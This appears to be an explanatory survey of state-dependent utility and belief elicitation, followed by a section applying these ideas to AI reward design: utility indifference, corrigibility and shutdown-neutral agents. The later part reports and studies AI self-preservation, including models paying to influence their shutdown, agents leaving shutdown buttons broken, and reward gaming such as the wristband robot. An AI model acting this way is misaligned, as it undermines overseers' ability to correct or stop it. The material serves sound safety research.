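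If the wife longed for her husband to recover but valued a dollar equally either way, g would be 1 and she would report her true belief.

### Raising the stakes

One response is to make the payments so large that the person's other interests hardly matter. Edi Karni proposed one such mechanism in 1999, and Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed another that year. According to Tsakas, both assume that the utilities in each state are bounded, and the belief each one elicits approaches the person's actual belief as the payments grow without limit.

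A simple case shows how a bound can help. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of a flood, after which they would need $1,000 of emergency supplies. The first $1,000 they receive after a flood is worth twice as much to them as usual, but every further dollar is worth the usual amount. We ask them to compare a prize staked on a flood with the same prize staked on no flood:

| Prize | Value after a flood, relative to no flood | Probability of a flood that their bets suggest |
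|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2 | 66.7% |
| $10,000 | 1.1 | 52.4% |
| $100,000 | 1.01 | 50.2% |

The flood never adds more than $1,000 to the value of a prize, so its effect becomes negligible when the prize is large enough. Without such a limit, raising the stakes doesn't reduce the distortion. The downhearted Mr Smith's bets would overstate his wife's chances as much with $1 million at stake as with $100.

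Even where there is a limit, the experimenter has to risk enormous sums or ask people to imagine them. Karni and Jaffray acknowledged this problem but had no better option at the time. If the prizes are imaginary, the method depends on hypothetical answers, which real payments were supposed to replace.

Jaffray and Karni's other mechanism is for people like the analyst, whose stake is hidden income. The experimenter first finds out how much she would receive in each state, then allows for it when measuring her belief. If a dollar turns out to be worth half as much to her when the share rises, the experimenter could double her reported odds to get the correct 1 to 1. The method takes a lot of data, and it wouldn't work for the wife, whose stake in her husband's recovery is not a sum of money.

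### Agents that can influence the state

Ann and Ben made the same bets about the river, but only Ben would pay for sandbags. Jacques Drèze argued from 1961 onwards that we can learn an agent's beliefs by watching how it uses its influence over events. This method, which economists call the moral hazard approach, supplements simple bets with the agent's choices among acts when it can also change the probabilities of the states.

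Ben thinks the chance of a flood is 0.75 without sandbags and 0.65 with them. His bets alone would also fit Ann's probability of 0.5, which we get by multiplying his 0.75 and 0.25 by 2/3 and 2. But if we apply the same multipliers to his probabilities with sandbags, we get 0.65 × 2/3 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.13, and probabilities can't add up to 1.13. Any multipliers x and y have to satisfy both

0.75x + 0.25y = 1 and 0.65x + 0.35y = 1.

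The only solution is x = y = 1, which leaves Ben's beliefs as they were.

Baccelli extends this argument to any finite number of states. The agent needs at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose a manager can influence whether her company makes a low, middling or high profit, and she has three ways of running it:

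| | Her probabilities (low, middling, high) | Alternative probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First way | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second way | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Third way | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

She can make a middling profit more likely, but a high profit remains three times as likely as a low one whatever she does. The alternative probabilities, which make high and low profits equally likely, fit her choices just as well if we multiply her utilities by 1/2 for a low profit, 1 for a middling one and 3/2 for a high one. Because she can't affect the ratio between the probabilities of high and low profits, her choices can't reveal what she thinks it is.

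Even with enough independent sets of probabilities, the agent's influence may not show in its choices. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives counterexamples to both Baccelli's result and an earlier theorem by Drèze. In the counterexample to Baccelli's result, an agent gives each of two states a probability of 1/2, except when it holds an act that pays nothing in either state, in which case it gives them probabilities of 1 and 0. The two sets of probabilities are linearly independent, but an act that pays nothing is worth nothing whatever the probabilities, so the second set never affects a choice and the agent behaves exactly like one without influence. Baccelli's result excludes probabilities of zero, but the example works just as well with 0.9 and 0.1.

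Mononen's example against Drèze concerns an agent that could make one of the states less likely but never wants to. Mr Smith would be such an agent if he could improve his wife's chances of survival by nursing her and would nurse her as well as he could whatever bets he held. We could learn his belief from his influence over her survival only if some bets changed how he nursed her.

Effort also usually has a cost, which creates a further ambiguity. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli considers these two acts:

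| Act | First state | Second state | Third state | Equivalent sum for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $49 | $25 | $1 | $25 |
| g | $2 | $2 | $32 | $8 |

The last column fits a risk-neutral agent that cannot influence which state occurs and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. It also fits an agent that works to make the better payoffs more likely. If this agent holds f, it changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but the effort lowers the utility of $x to √x. Its expected utility is 5, the same as for $25 with certainty. If it holds g, the probabilities become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the utility of $x becomes log₂ x. Its expected utility is 3, the same as for $8 with certainty.

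We can construct such an agent for any number of acts, and it will satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an observer would have no sign that it was influencing anything. Drèze and Karni knew that costly effort could make their methods fail, but Baccelli notes that neither pointed out that this can happen even when the agent satisfies Savage's postulates.

In papers from 2011 onwards, Karni collects more data by letting the agent choose both its actions and its bets after seeing different signals. But Tsakas points out that an approach that depends on the agent's influence over events can only be used for events that haven't happened yet. It can't be used, for example, to elicit a juror's belief about whether the defendant committed the crime, because the juror can't affect that.

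### Choices under varied information

The flood alarm didn't help us distinguish Ann from Ben, because it changed their bets in the same way. But they disagreed about how often it would sound, and Jay Lu's 2019 method uses how often an agent receives each kind of signal.

Suppose a credit check flags 80 per cent of the applicants who would default on a loan and 30 per cent of those who would repay it. A loan officer rejects everyone the check flags and nobody else. We can't see the results of the check, but we see him reject 40 per cent of applicants. If p is the share he expects to default, then

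0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4,

so p is 0.2. His dislike of defaults affects whether he follows the check, but not how often it flags someone. If we didn't know how accurate the check was, we could use Lu's method to work this out by comparing his choices under two checks, one more informative than the other.

This calculation assumes that the officer expects flags as often as they occur. Suppose he wrongly believes that 40 per cent of applicants would default. He then expects the check to flag half of all applicants, but it still flags only 40 per cent, and he rejects those. We would wrongly conclude that he believes the true default rate, 20 per cent.

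The method also needs many independent cases. Tsakas considers it suitable for lending, hiring and medical advice, but not for an event that happens only once, such as the husband's recovery or a particular election.

### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas's method works for events that happen only once. The wife bets on a proxy rather than on her husband's recovery, and she doesn't care about the proxy once she knows whether he has recovered.

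Suppose her husband is in a clinical trial of a promising drug. She knows that he had a 0.5 chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he received. He doesn't know he is in a trial, so the placebo can't affect him psychologically. We ask her how likely it is that he received the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he stays paralysed.

We use a scoring rule to pay her for accuracy, but only on the answer that matches what happens to him. If he recovers, only her first answer counts. A dollar may then be worth eight times as much to her, but this multiplies the value of every possible answer's payment by eight, so it doesn't change which answer is best. The same reasoning applies to her second answer.

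Suppose she answers 0.6 if he recovers and 0.3 if he doesn't. The average of these answers, weighted by her probability q that he will recover, has to equal the known chance of 0.5:

0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.5.

This gives q = 2/3, and we can fill in the rest of her beliefs:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

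The 2/3 includes the chance that he is receiving a helpful drug, but we wanted to know what she would believe without the trial. Since the placebo does nothing, the placebo row gives this as 0.27/0.50, or about 0.53.

We can now also learn what money is worth to her. She puts the odds of his recovery at 8 to 7, and her indifference to the insurance implied that these odds multiplied by g equal 9. So g is about 7.9, which means a dollar is worth about 7.9 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. In Tsakas's own example, answers of 0.8 and 0.4 give a 0.25 chance of recovery, a 0.10 chance with the placebo, and a g of 81.

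### The theorem

Write S for the set of states, T for the set of values the proxy can take, and μ for the belief we want to learn. Let π be the agent's probability over combinations of the two, with π_S and π_T for the parts that concern the state and the proxy. Tsakas sets four conditions:

| | Condition | In the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Given the state, the agent has no stake in the proxy | Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care what he received |
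| P1 | Some event E about the proxy is uninformative: π_S(·\|E) = μ | Learning that he received the placebo would leave her with the belief she held before the trial |
| P2 | The agent's belief π_T matches a known, objective probability | She accepts that he had a 0.5 chance of receiving the drug |
| P3 | The distributions π_T(·\|s), one for each state s, are linearly independent | Her two answers differ |

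The theorem states that if P0, P1 and P2 hold, the method identifies μ uniquely if and only if P3 also holds. The proof generalises the calculation for the wife. For every value t of the proxy,

π_T(t) = Σ π_S(s) · π_T(t|s),

where the sum runs over all the states. P2 gives us the left-hand side, and P0 lets us elicit each π_T(t|s) with an ordinary scoring rule. The only unknowns are the probabilities π_S(s), and these equations have exactly one solution when P3 holds. Multiplying π_S(s) by π_T(t|s) gives the probability of each combination, and P1 tells us which of these to use to calculate μ.

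If both of the wife's answers had been 0.5, every value of q would have fitted them. A proxy also needs at least as many possible values as there are states. If her husband could recover fully, partially or not at all, knowing whether he got the drug or the placebo would not be enough, but a trial with two doses and a placebo might be.

We can't test P0, P1 or P2 with choices among acts, and we can test P3 only if we accept P0. Tsakas gives axioms that an agent's choices must satisfy if T is a proxy. A violation can show that T is not a proxy, but no choices can prove that it is one.

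### Why a proxy is like an instrumental variable

Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in economics. For example, researchers may want to know how much an extra year of education raises wages. Comparing the wages of people with more and less education may mislead them, because people who study longer may also be more able. So they look for something that affects how long people study but has no other effect on their wages, such as living near a college. They can't fully test the assumption that it has no other effect, but they can look for a case in which the assumption is plausible.

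Similarly, we can plausibly assume that once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, though we can't plausibly assume that she doesn't care whether he recovers. If we doubt one proxy, we can look for another.

If we worried about placebo effects, we could use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery but nothing else. We would ask her how likely he is to carry it if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Her current belief already allows for both possibilities, so the uninformative event E is that he either has the gene or doesn't. If she answered 0.6 and 0.3 again, her belief that he will recover would be 2/3, and we wouldn't need to adjust for a placebo effect.

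*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) also describes proxies for beliefs about averages. For example, if a campaign adviser knows how many voters are women, asking the adviser about the gender of a randomly chosen voter could measure their belief about a candidate's share of the vote.

When no suitable proxy exists, an experimenter can usually make one. In the wife's case, the experimenter could collect predictions from doctors, medical students or AI tools, and put a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. The experimenter then adds some blank balls, half green and half red, that don't stand for any prediction. Suppose someone draws a green ball, and we tell the wife that half of the green balls stand for predictions. If she says this ball has a 0.6 chance of standing for a prediction if her husband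 recovers and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't, the same calculation as for the drug trial gives 0.53. She can have any opinion of the predictors, as long as she thinks their predictions carry some information.

Tsakas suggests a variant for elections. We would show voters a poll that may or may not come from a genuine source, and ask how likely it is to be genuine if their candidate wins and if they lose. The donation test could show whether the Democrat had exaggerated her candidate's chances, but this method would also give us her actual belief. Researchers could use it to measure how much Democrats and Republicans really disagree.

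### What if the wife cares about the proxy?

Suppose the drug has lasting side effects that are expensive to treat, so that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to the wife if her husband received the drug, whether or not he recovers. This violates P0. Her beliefs are the same as before, but a payment now appeals to her more if he received the drug. Each of her answers is distorted:

| | True belief | Her answer |
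|---|---|---|
| Chance he received the drug if he recovers | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Chance he received the drug if he stays paralysed | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Using her answers in the calculation gives a 36 per cent chance of recovery, and 22 per cent with the placebo, when she actually believes 53. These numbers look reasonable, so we would not notice the error. If a dollar were worth 2.5 times as much to her with the drug, both of her answers would be above 0.5, so no average of them could equal the known chance of 0.5, and we would know something was wrong.

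Violating P2 also causes errors. If she suspected that the doctors had given the drug to only 45 per cent of patients, answers of 0.6 and 0.3 would mean she gave her husband a 36 per cent chance of recovery with the placebo. We would still calculate 53 per cent because we would use the official figure.

Small mistakes in her answers matter too. If she said 0.55 instead of 0.6, we would conclude that she gave him a 72 per cent chance of recovery without the trial. Such mistakes seem likely, because she has to reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. The method also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which people often don't. Tsakas proposes using a separate task to measure how she updates, and correcting for it.

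The method doesn't work for the devastated Mr Smith. His answer on the supposition that his wife dies would earn him money only if she died, and money would then be worth nothing to him, so the payment gives him no reason to answer truthfully.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Choices can reveal more under rival theories such as maxmin expected utility, in which the agent judges each act by the least favourable of a range of probabilities.

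Mononen illustrates this with someone who buys health insurance without any idea how likely they are to be injured. They consider every probability from 0 to 1, so they judge a plan by the worse of its two outcomes and buy cover until both are equally good. If their chosen plan leaves them with $130 when injured and $90 when healthy, we learn that they value these two outcomes equally. We could not infer this from the same purchase by someone who maximised expected utility, because their choice would also depend on how likely they thought an injury was.

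The range doesn't have to be this wide. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of a flood is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. If we try to rescale its probabilities with multipliers x and y, we need 0.3x + 0.7y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 1, and again the only solution is x = y = 1. Baccelli explains that this case resembles Ben's sandbags because the probability used to evaluate an act, here the least favourable one, varies from act to act, even though the agent has no influence on the river. Baccelli uses this to reject Drèze's claim that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only if the agent can influence the state.

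Mononen proves a more general result for dual-self expected utility, a model that Madhav Chandrasekher and colleagues published in 2022. The agent has a collection 𝒫 of sets of probability distributions and values an act f at

U(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of [min over p in P of Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s)].

On one reading, an optimistic self chooses a set P from 𝒫 to make the act look as good as possible, and a pessimistic self then chooses the distribution in P that makes it look as bad as possible. If 𝒫 contains only one set, the model reduces to maxmin expected utility. Several other well-known theories are also special cases.

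Mononen takes the smallest convex set that contains all the distributions the agent needs. Choices determine this set uniquely, and the utilities up to a common zero and unit, if and only if the agent's uncertainty is "full-dimensional". With two states, the agent must consider more than one probability. With three, each possible distribution is a point in a triangle, and the set must cover an area of the triangle. The manager's three distributions would fail because they lie along a straight line. Expected utility, which Mononen calls a "knife-edge case", also fails because it uses only a single point.

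An observer can find the utilities by looking for what Mononen calls crisp acts. An act is crisp if mixing it in the same proportion with each of two other acts never changes how the agent ranks those two, so it offers no hedge against uncertainty. When uncertainty is full-dimensional, an act is crisp exactly when its payoffs have the same utility in every state. The insurance that left the buyer with $130 or $90 is an example. But confirming that an act is crisp requires comparing a great many mixtures.

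Mononen also considers a broader model in which the agent gives some distributions more weight than others. Choices still determine the range of probabilities and how much extra money is worth in each state, but not how good or bad each state is in itself.

Neither model helps if the agent is certain of an event's probability. If Mr Smith is sure that his wife has exactly a 50% chance of survival, his choices won't show how much less he would value money if she died, even if he is very unsure about everything else. Mononen also notes Karni's 2020 finding that the problem persists in one theory outside expected utility, in which an agent's probabilities depend on how its payoffs rank.

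Even when choices determine a unique set of probabilities, Baccelli doubts that the set represents only the agent's beliefs. If choices imply that the chance of a flood is between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent may be that unsure, or it may believe the chance lies in a much narrower range but be very cautious about acting on that belief.

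## What happens when an AI agent's reward depends on an event?

We can only infer how much a dollar would be worth to a person after a flood. For an AI agent, the designer decides this in advance by writing the reward function. But a reward that depends on an event can give the agent a reason to cause the event, prevent it or ignore it.

### Environment states and states of nature

In reinforcement learning, designers usually write the reward as R(s, a), a number that depends on the environment state s and the agent's action a. This is not by itself a state-dependent utility, although it resembles the economist's u(x, s). Suppose a warehouse robot earns more points for a delivery if its battery is full. The battery's charge is part of the environment state, and the robot can change it by plugging itself in, so a full battery is simply a goal for the robot.

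A robot that earns ten points for a delivery on a working day and one point on a holiday has a state-dependent utility, because it can't change which kind of day it is. To write this as a reward, we need a third argument, R(s, a, θ), where θ is something the agent may be uncertain about but never influences, such as the kind of day.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define the difference in terms of probability. They call an event "unriggable" if its probability, given what has happened so far, doesn't depend on how the agent will act. An unriggable event is close to a state of nature. The agent can still gather evidence about it, as the robot would by looking at a calendar. If X is unriggable, a designer can safely use the reward

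R = I · R₁ + (1 − I) · R₀,

where I is 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a state-dependent utility. If the agent can influence X, the same formula rewards it for making X more likely whenever it expects to earn more from R₁ than from R₀.

Preferences can also depend on how the agent reached its current state. For example, two people with the same savings may want different things because one is used to spending more. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much of the past a model of such an agent must include. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, every future plan is equally good after either, and this remains true after any further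 step that both could take.

Haskell can split the remaining memory into a part for beliefs and a part for tastes under additional conditions. A run of wet days might change only a person's forecast, while a habit of spending might change only what they enjoy. A long illness could change both, by making someone expect more illness and enjoy spending less, which would make the two parts hard to separate. Haskell's belief part also includes whatever affects the agent's attitude to risk, so it is broader than a probability.

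### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "indifference" methods have three aims. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence that event. The second is to make the agent behave as if an event could not happen (effective disbelief). The third is to change smoothly from one reward to another without the agent trying to hasten or resist the change.

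One example is a robot at a concert venue. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and a person's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give someone a wristband, refuse them one or ask for ID, and it loses a point for asking. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1 per cent chance a human will check the person's ID, correct any mistake and take a point from the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without one.

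Either reward works well by itself. With only the door reward, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults, and with only the bar reward, it serves people who have wristbands. With both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per person. Going by people's looks would earn it about 0.50, because only half of them could buy a drink.

One solution is to make the bar reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. However, whether the customer actually has a wristband no longer affects the reward, so staff can't use wristbands to control the robot.

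Another solution is to count drinks only for customers whose ID a human has checked. The robot gains a point for serving a checked customer who had valid ID and loses one for serving a checked customer who didn't. It can't influence who gets checked and usually doesn't know who has been, so it treats every customer as someone who might have been checked. This ties the reward to real human decisions, but it requires humans to check some customers at random.

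### Acting as if an event were impossible

Suppose event E has a probability of 0.9, and an agent has to choose between two options:

| Option | Reward if E happens | Reward if E doesn't happen | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A normal agent takes A. Now suppose the designer fixes the agent's reward at c whenever E happens, whichever option it chose. A is then worth 0.9c and B is worth 0.9c + 0.1, so the agent takes B. An agent that thought E was impossible would also take B.

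Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this works for any unriggable event. The agent's expected reward is

P(E) · c + P(not E) · (expected reward if E doesn't happen),

and its actions affect only the expression in brackets. An agent that thought E was impossible would maximise the same expression. The designer has deliberately created a null event of the kind that made the devastated husband look certain of his wife's survival.

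The agent still believes that E has a probability of 0.9. Designers could instead try to convince it that E is impossible, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the two approaches as equivalent in a certain sense. But an agent with a false belief might discover the truth, or draw further false conclusions that make it less capable, as Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

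The constant reward stops working as intended if the agent can influence E. The agent expects to earn c if E happens and 1 if it doesn't, since it will take B. If q is the probability of E, its expected reward is 1 + q(c − 1):

| Constant c | Expected reward if q = 0.5 | If q = 0.9 | If q = 1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Works to prevent E |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Leaves E alone |
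| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | Works to cause E |

With a constant of 0, the agent would give up as much as 0.4 points to lower the probability of E from 0.9 to 0.5. A constant of 1 removes this motive, but only because B's reward is also 1. If B's reward rose to 3, the agent would again have a reason to prevent E.

Effective disbelief could also make it safer to use an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose an oracle earns points for correctly predicting tomorrow's share price. If it announces a crash, investors may sell and make the prediction come true, so the oracle might do best to announce whatever price is easiest to bring about. To avoid this, the designer could delete one answer in a hundred at random before anyone reads it, reward accuracy only on the deleted answers, and give a constant reward for the rest. The oracle would then do best to predict what will happen if nobody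 reads its answer.

The oracle would gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but its forecast would be for a world in which they hadn't seen it, so it could be wrong if they acted on it. The oracle must also be unable to influence the deletions. If it expected to earn more from an unread answer than the constant reward for a read one, it would have a reason to get its answers deleted.

### Compensating the agent

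*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's solution was to make the AI value being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run, so that it would have no reason to take the detonator.

Let X be the event in question and h everything that happened before it. Write U(h, X) for the average utility the AI can expect if X happens after h, and U(h, not X) for the average if it doesn't. Armstrong replaces the AI's utility function u with a new one, v:

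v = u if X doesn't happen,

v = u − U(h, X) + U(h, not X) if X happens.

The term u preserves the AI's ranking of what can happen after X. Subtracting U(h, X) removes the utility the AI expects on average if X happens, and adding U(h, not X) replaces it with the utility the AI expects if X doesn't happen. The average of v is then the same whether or not X happens, so the AI gains nothing by changing the probability of X.

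We can apply this to the agent that chose between A and B before finding out whether E would happen:

| Option | Utility if E doesn't happen | Utility if E happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 − 10 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |

The agent takes B and is indifferent to how likely E is. If B's reward when E doesn't happen rose to 3, its compensated utility when E does happen would also rise to 3, so the designer wouldn't have to find a new constant.

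The compensation changes how good or bad a state is in itself, as the Anscombe-Aumann term b(s) does. This matters here because the agent may be able to influence the state. The compensation also changes the choice between A and B because, unlike b(s), it depends on what the agent did before the event.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar payment to replace one reward, R, with another, R′. When the change happens, the agent receives

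C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected to earn under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects to earn under the new one. Before the change, the agent does what is best for R, because C cancels anything it could gain by preparing for R′. Afterwards, C is fixed and the agent does what is best for R′. If the wristband robot received this payment on moving from the door to the bar, it would have no reason to give out extra wristbands.

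One weakness is that the agent has no reason to protect C, because deleting C from its own program would not change its expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′). This would make C more stable but also give the agent a slight interest in the new reward before the change.

### What would have happened otherwise?

To calculate the compensation, we need to know what the agent could have expected if the event hadn't happened. There can be more than one reasonable answer, and the one we choose affects the agent's behaviour.

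Suppose a robot runs a machine that has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault. Inspecting the machine loses the robot 1 point but saves it 50 points if there is a fault, so the robot gains 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 points on average by inspecting. The robot's supervisors will press a stop button if and only if there is a fault. If the compensation makes the robot indifferent to whether they press the button, it will plan as if nobody will press it. That would mean there is no fault, so the robot won't inspect the machine.

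The designer could instead make one press in a thousand fail at random, and make the robot indifferent between a press that works and one that fails. The robot would then plan as if any press would fail. This leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent, so the robot would inspect the machine.

Armstrong also preferred X to be a random physical event, ideally a quantum measurement, because if the AI worked out that X was certain to happen, calculating what it could expect if X didn't happen would mean dividing zero by zero. He warned that an AI that redesigns itself might not preserve its indifference. It might also raise the value of turning against humanity in situations that X doesn't cover.

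When the comparison starts also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that, when it shuts down, receives the reward it would have expected once it reached the button. This agent may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests instead giving it the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

### The shutdown problem

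Nate Soares and colleagues made shutdown the main test for these methods in a 2015 paper on "corrigible" agents, which accept correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their four demands. A corrigible agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve their ability to correct it as it develops.

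The indifference approach to shutdown uses two utility functions, u_N for the agent's normal task and u_S for shutting down:

U = u_N if nobody presses the button,

U = u_S + C if somebody does, where C = E[u_N | no press] − E[u_S | press].

Both expectations are those the agent has just before the button is or isn't pressed. Suppose a robot expects 100 points from carrying on with its work and 5 from shutting down properly. C is then 95, so the robot expects 100 points whether or not the button is pressed and has no reason to guard the button or press it. After a press, C is fixed, and the robot can earn the other 5 points only by shutting down properly.

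Before the shutdown button is pressed, the agent ignores the possibility of shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) describes such an agent as pursuing its normal objective and "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur". Thornley and colleagues credit Soares and colleagues with the same finding, and add that the agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

Suppose the robot's button breaks and repairing it would lose the robot 1 point. A working button makes a difference only if somebody presses it, and the compensation cancels that difference. The robot therefore leaves the button broken, which violates the third demand. It would even dismantle a working button if using the parts for its normal task gained it a point.

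*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tries to solve this by adding a penalty and other safeguards. It argues that the resulting agent meets six requirements, including that any agents it builds will also shut down when told to. The agent has an incentive to protect its own reward function, which contains the shutdown behaviour. The argument depends on several conditions and assumes that the normal reward contains no explicit incentive to manipulate the button.

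### Agents that are neutral about when they shut down

Compensation makes the agent indifferent by creating an exact tie, which a small error can break. The agent with a constant reward of 1 left E alone, but a constant of 1.01 would have given it a reason to cause E. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that can influence a shutdown button will try to prevent a press if it prefers its prospects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers its prospects after one.

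Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. Under "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), the agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent until it shuts down. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between the two at random.

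Suppose an agent could shut down early after writing a report that scores 5, or later after writing one that scores 7 or 9. It prefers the late 9 to the late 7, but has no preference between the early 5 and either of them. No utility function can represent this, because all three reports would need the same utility. The early and late options aren't tied, so improving the late report to 10 still wouldn't give the agent a reason to delay its shutdown.

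Outside a simple test, an agent can rarely choose its exact lifespan, but it can often change the odds. Thornley argues that POST, together with other conditions that competent agents are likely to meet, leads to neutrality: the agent never pays to make one time of shutdown more likely than another. Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case and can spend some of its time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely:

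| | Chance of late shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script, but a neutral agent wouldn't, because the script lowers the agent's score whenever the agent shuts down.

A neutral agent treats the time of its shutdown much like a state of nature. Unlike an agent with effective disbelief, it can still care how well it does if it shuts down early, so it has a reason to prepare for that possibility.

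To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues have them repeat the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts. The reward in round i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m).

Here c is the agent's score, and m is the best possible score for the length of life it chose. N is how often it has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.81, and the agent chose a short life in the first round. In the second round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short life and 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember what it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, and then get the highest possible score for the chosen length.

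Their first experiments used simple agents that collected coins in small grids, where a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long lives and to collect coins effectively in both. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger neural networks and to language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had influenced some of their language model results. In October 2026 they reported new experiments with larger models and shuffled options.

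The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that, in unfamiliar grids, agents trained with the new reward collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length of life, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained four language models on 2,048 written scenarios, then tested them on problems like the legal summary. This table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to influence its shutdown:

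| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but none became neutral. A neutral agent would never pay to influence its shutdown, and in the main test all four models still did so about two thirds of the time or more. The training had a larger effect in the tests where influencing shutdown would raise the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

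Training a model to choose at random might just make all its answers noisier. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to write multiple-choice questions, they heavily favoured "C" as the correct answer. A model that always picks the same position can look random when someone shuffles the options. Cullen and colleagues checked for this by keeping the options in the same order, and almost all the randomness remained.

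Noise would push the percentages towards 50, but two of the models fell below 50 in the tests with small gains. The models also changed the time of shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when this would improve their work without any downside. These results suggest that the models learned something more specific than noise. However, Cullen and colleagues could not compare them with equally random models that had not had the new training. The models also only answered questions about shutdown and could not delay a real one.

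A method Hudson proposed in 2025 is closer to effective disbelief. According to Cullen and colleagues, it changes the training environment so that an agent acts as if it could reject shutdown requests without giving anything up, but accepts them once they arrive.

### Is neutrality worth its cost?

Thorstad objects that neutral agents pass up opportunities that their users would want them to take. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins instead of one, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time. The neutral agent would still press it only half the time if the extra steps were worth 100 coins.

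Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length of life. They acknowledge this and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense. The legal summary shows that the loss remains when the agent can only change the odds. A neutral agent leaves the odds alone and gives up 0.4 points on average. A user might accept that loss to keep control over when the agent stops, but might not if extra time were worth much more.

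Neutrality also leaves part of the shutdown problem unsolved. An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown might build other agents that resist being shut down, if this helped it achieve its goals regardless of how long it ran. When asked about this, one of the researchers said that POST alone doesn't rule it out. However, a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice and could intervene.

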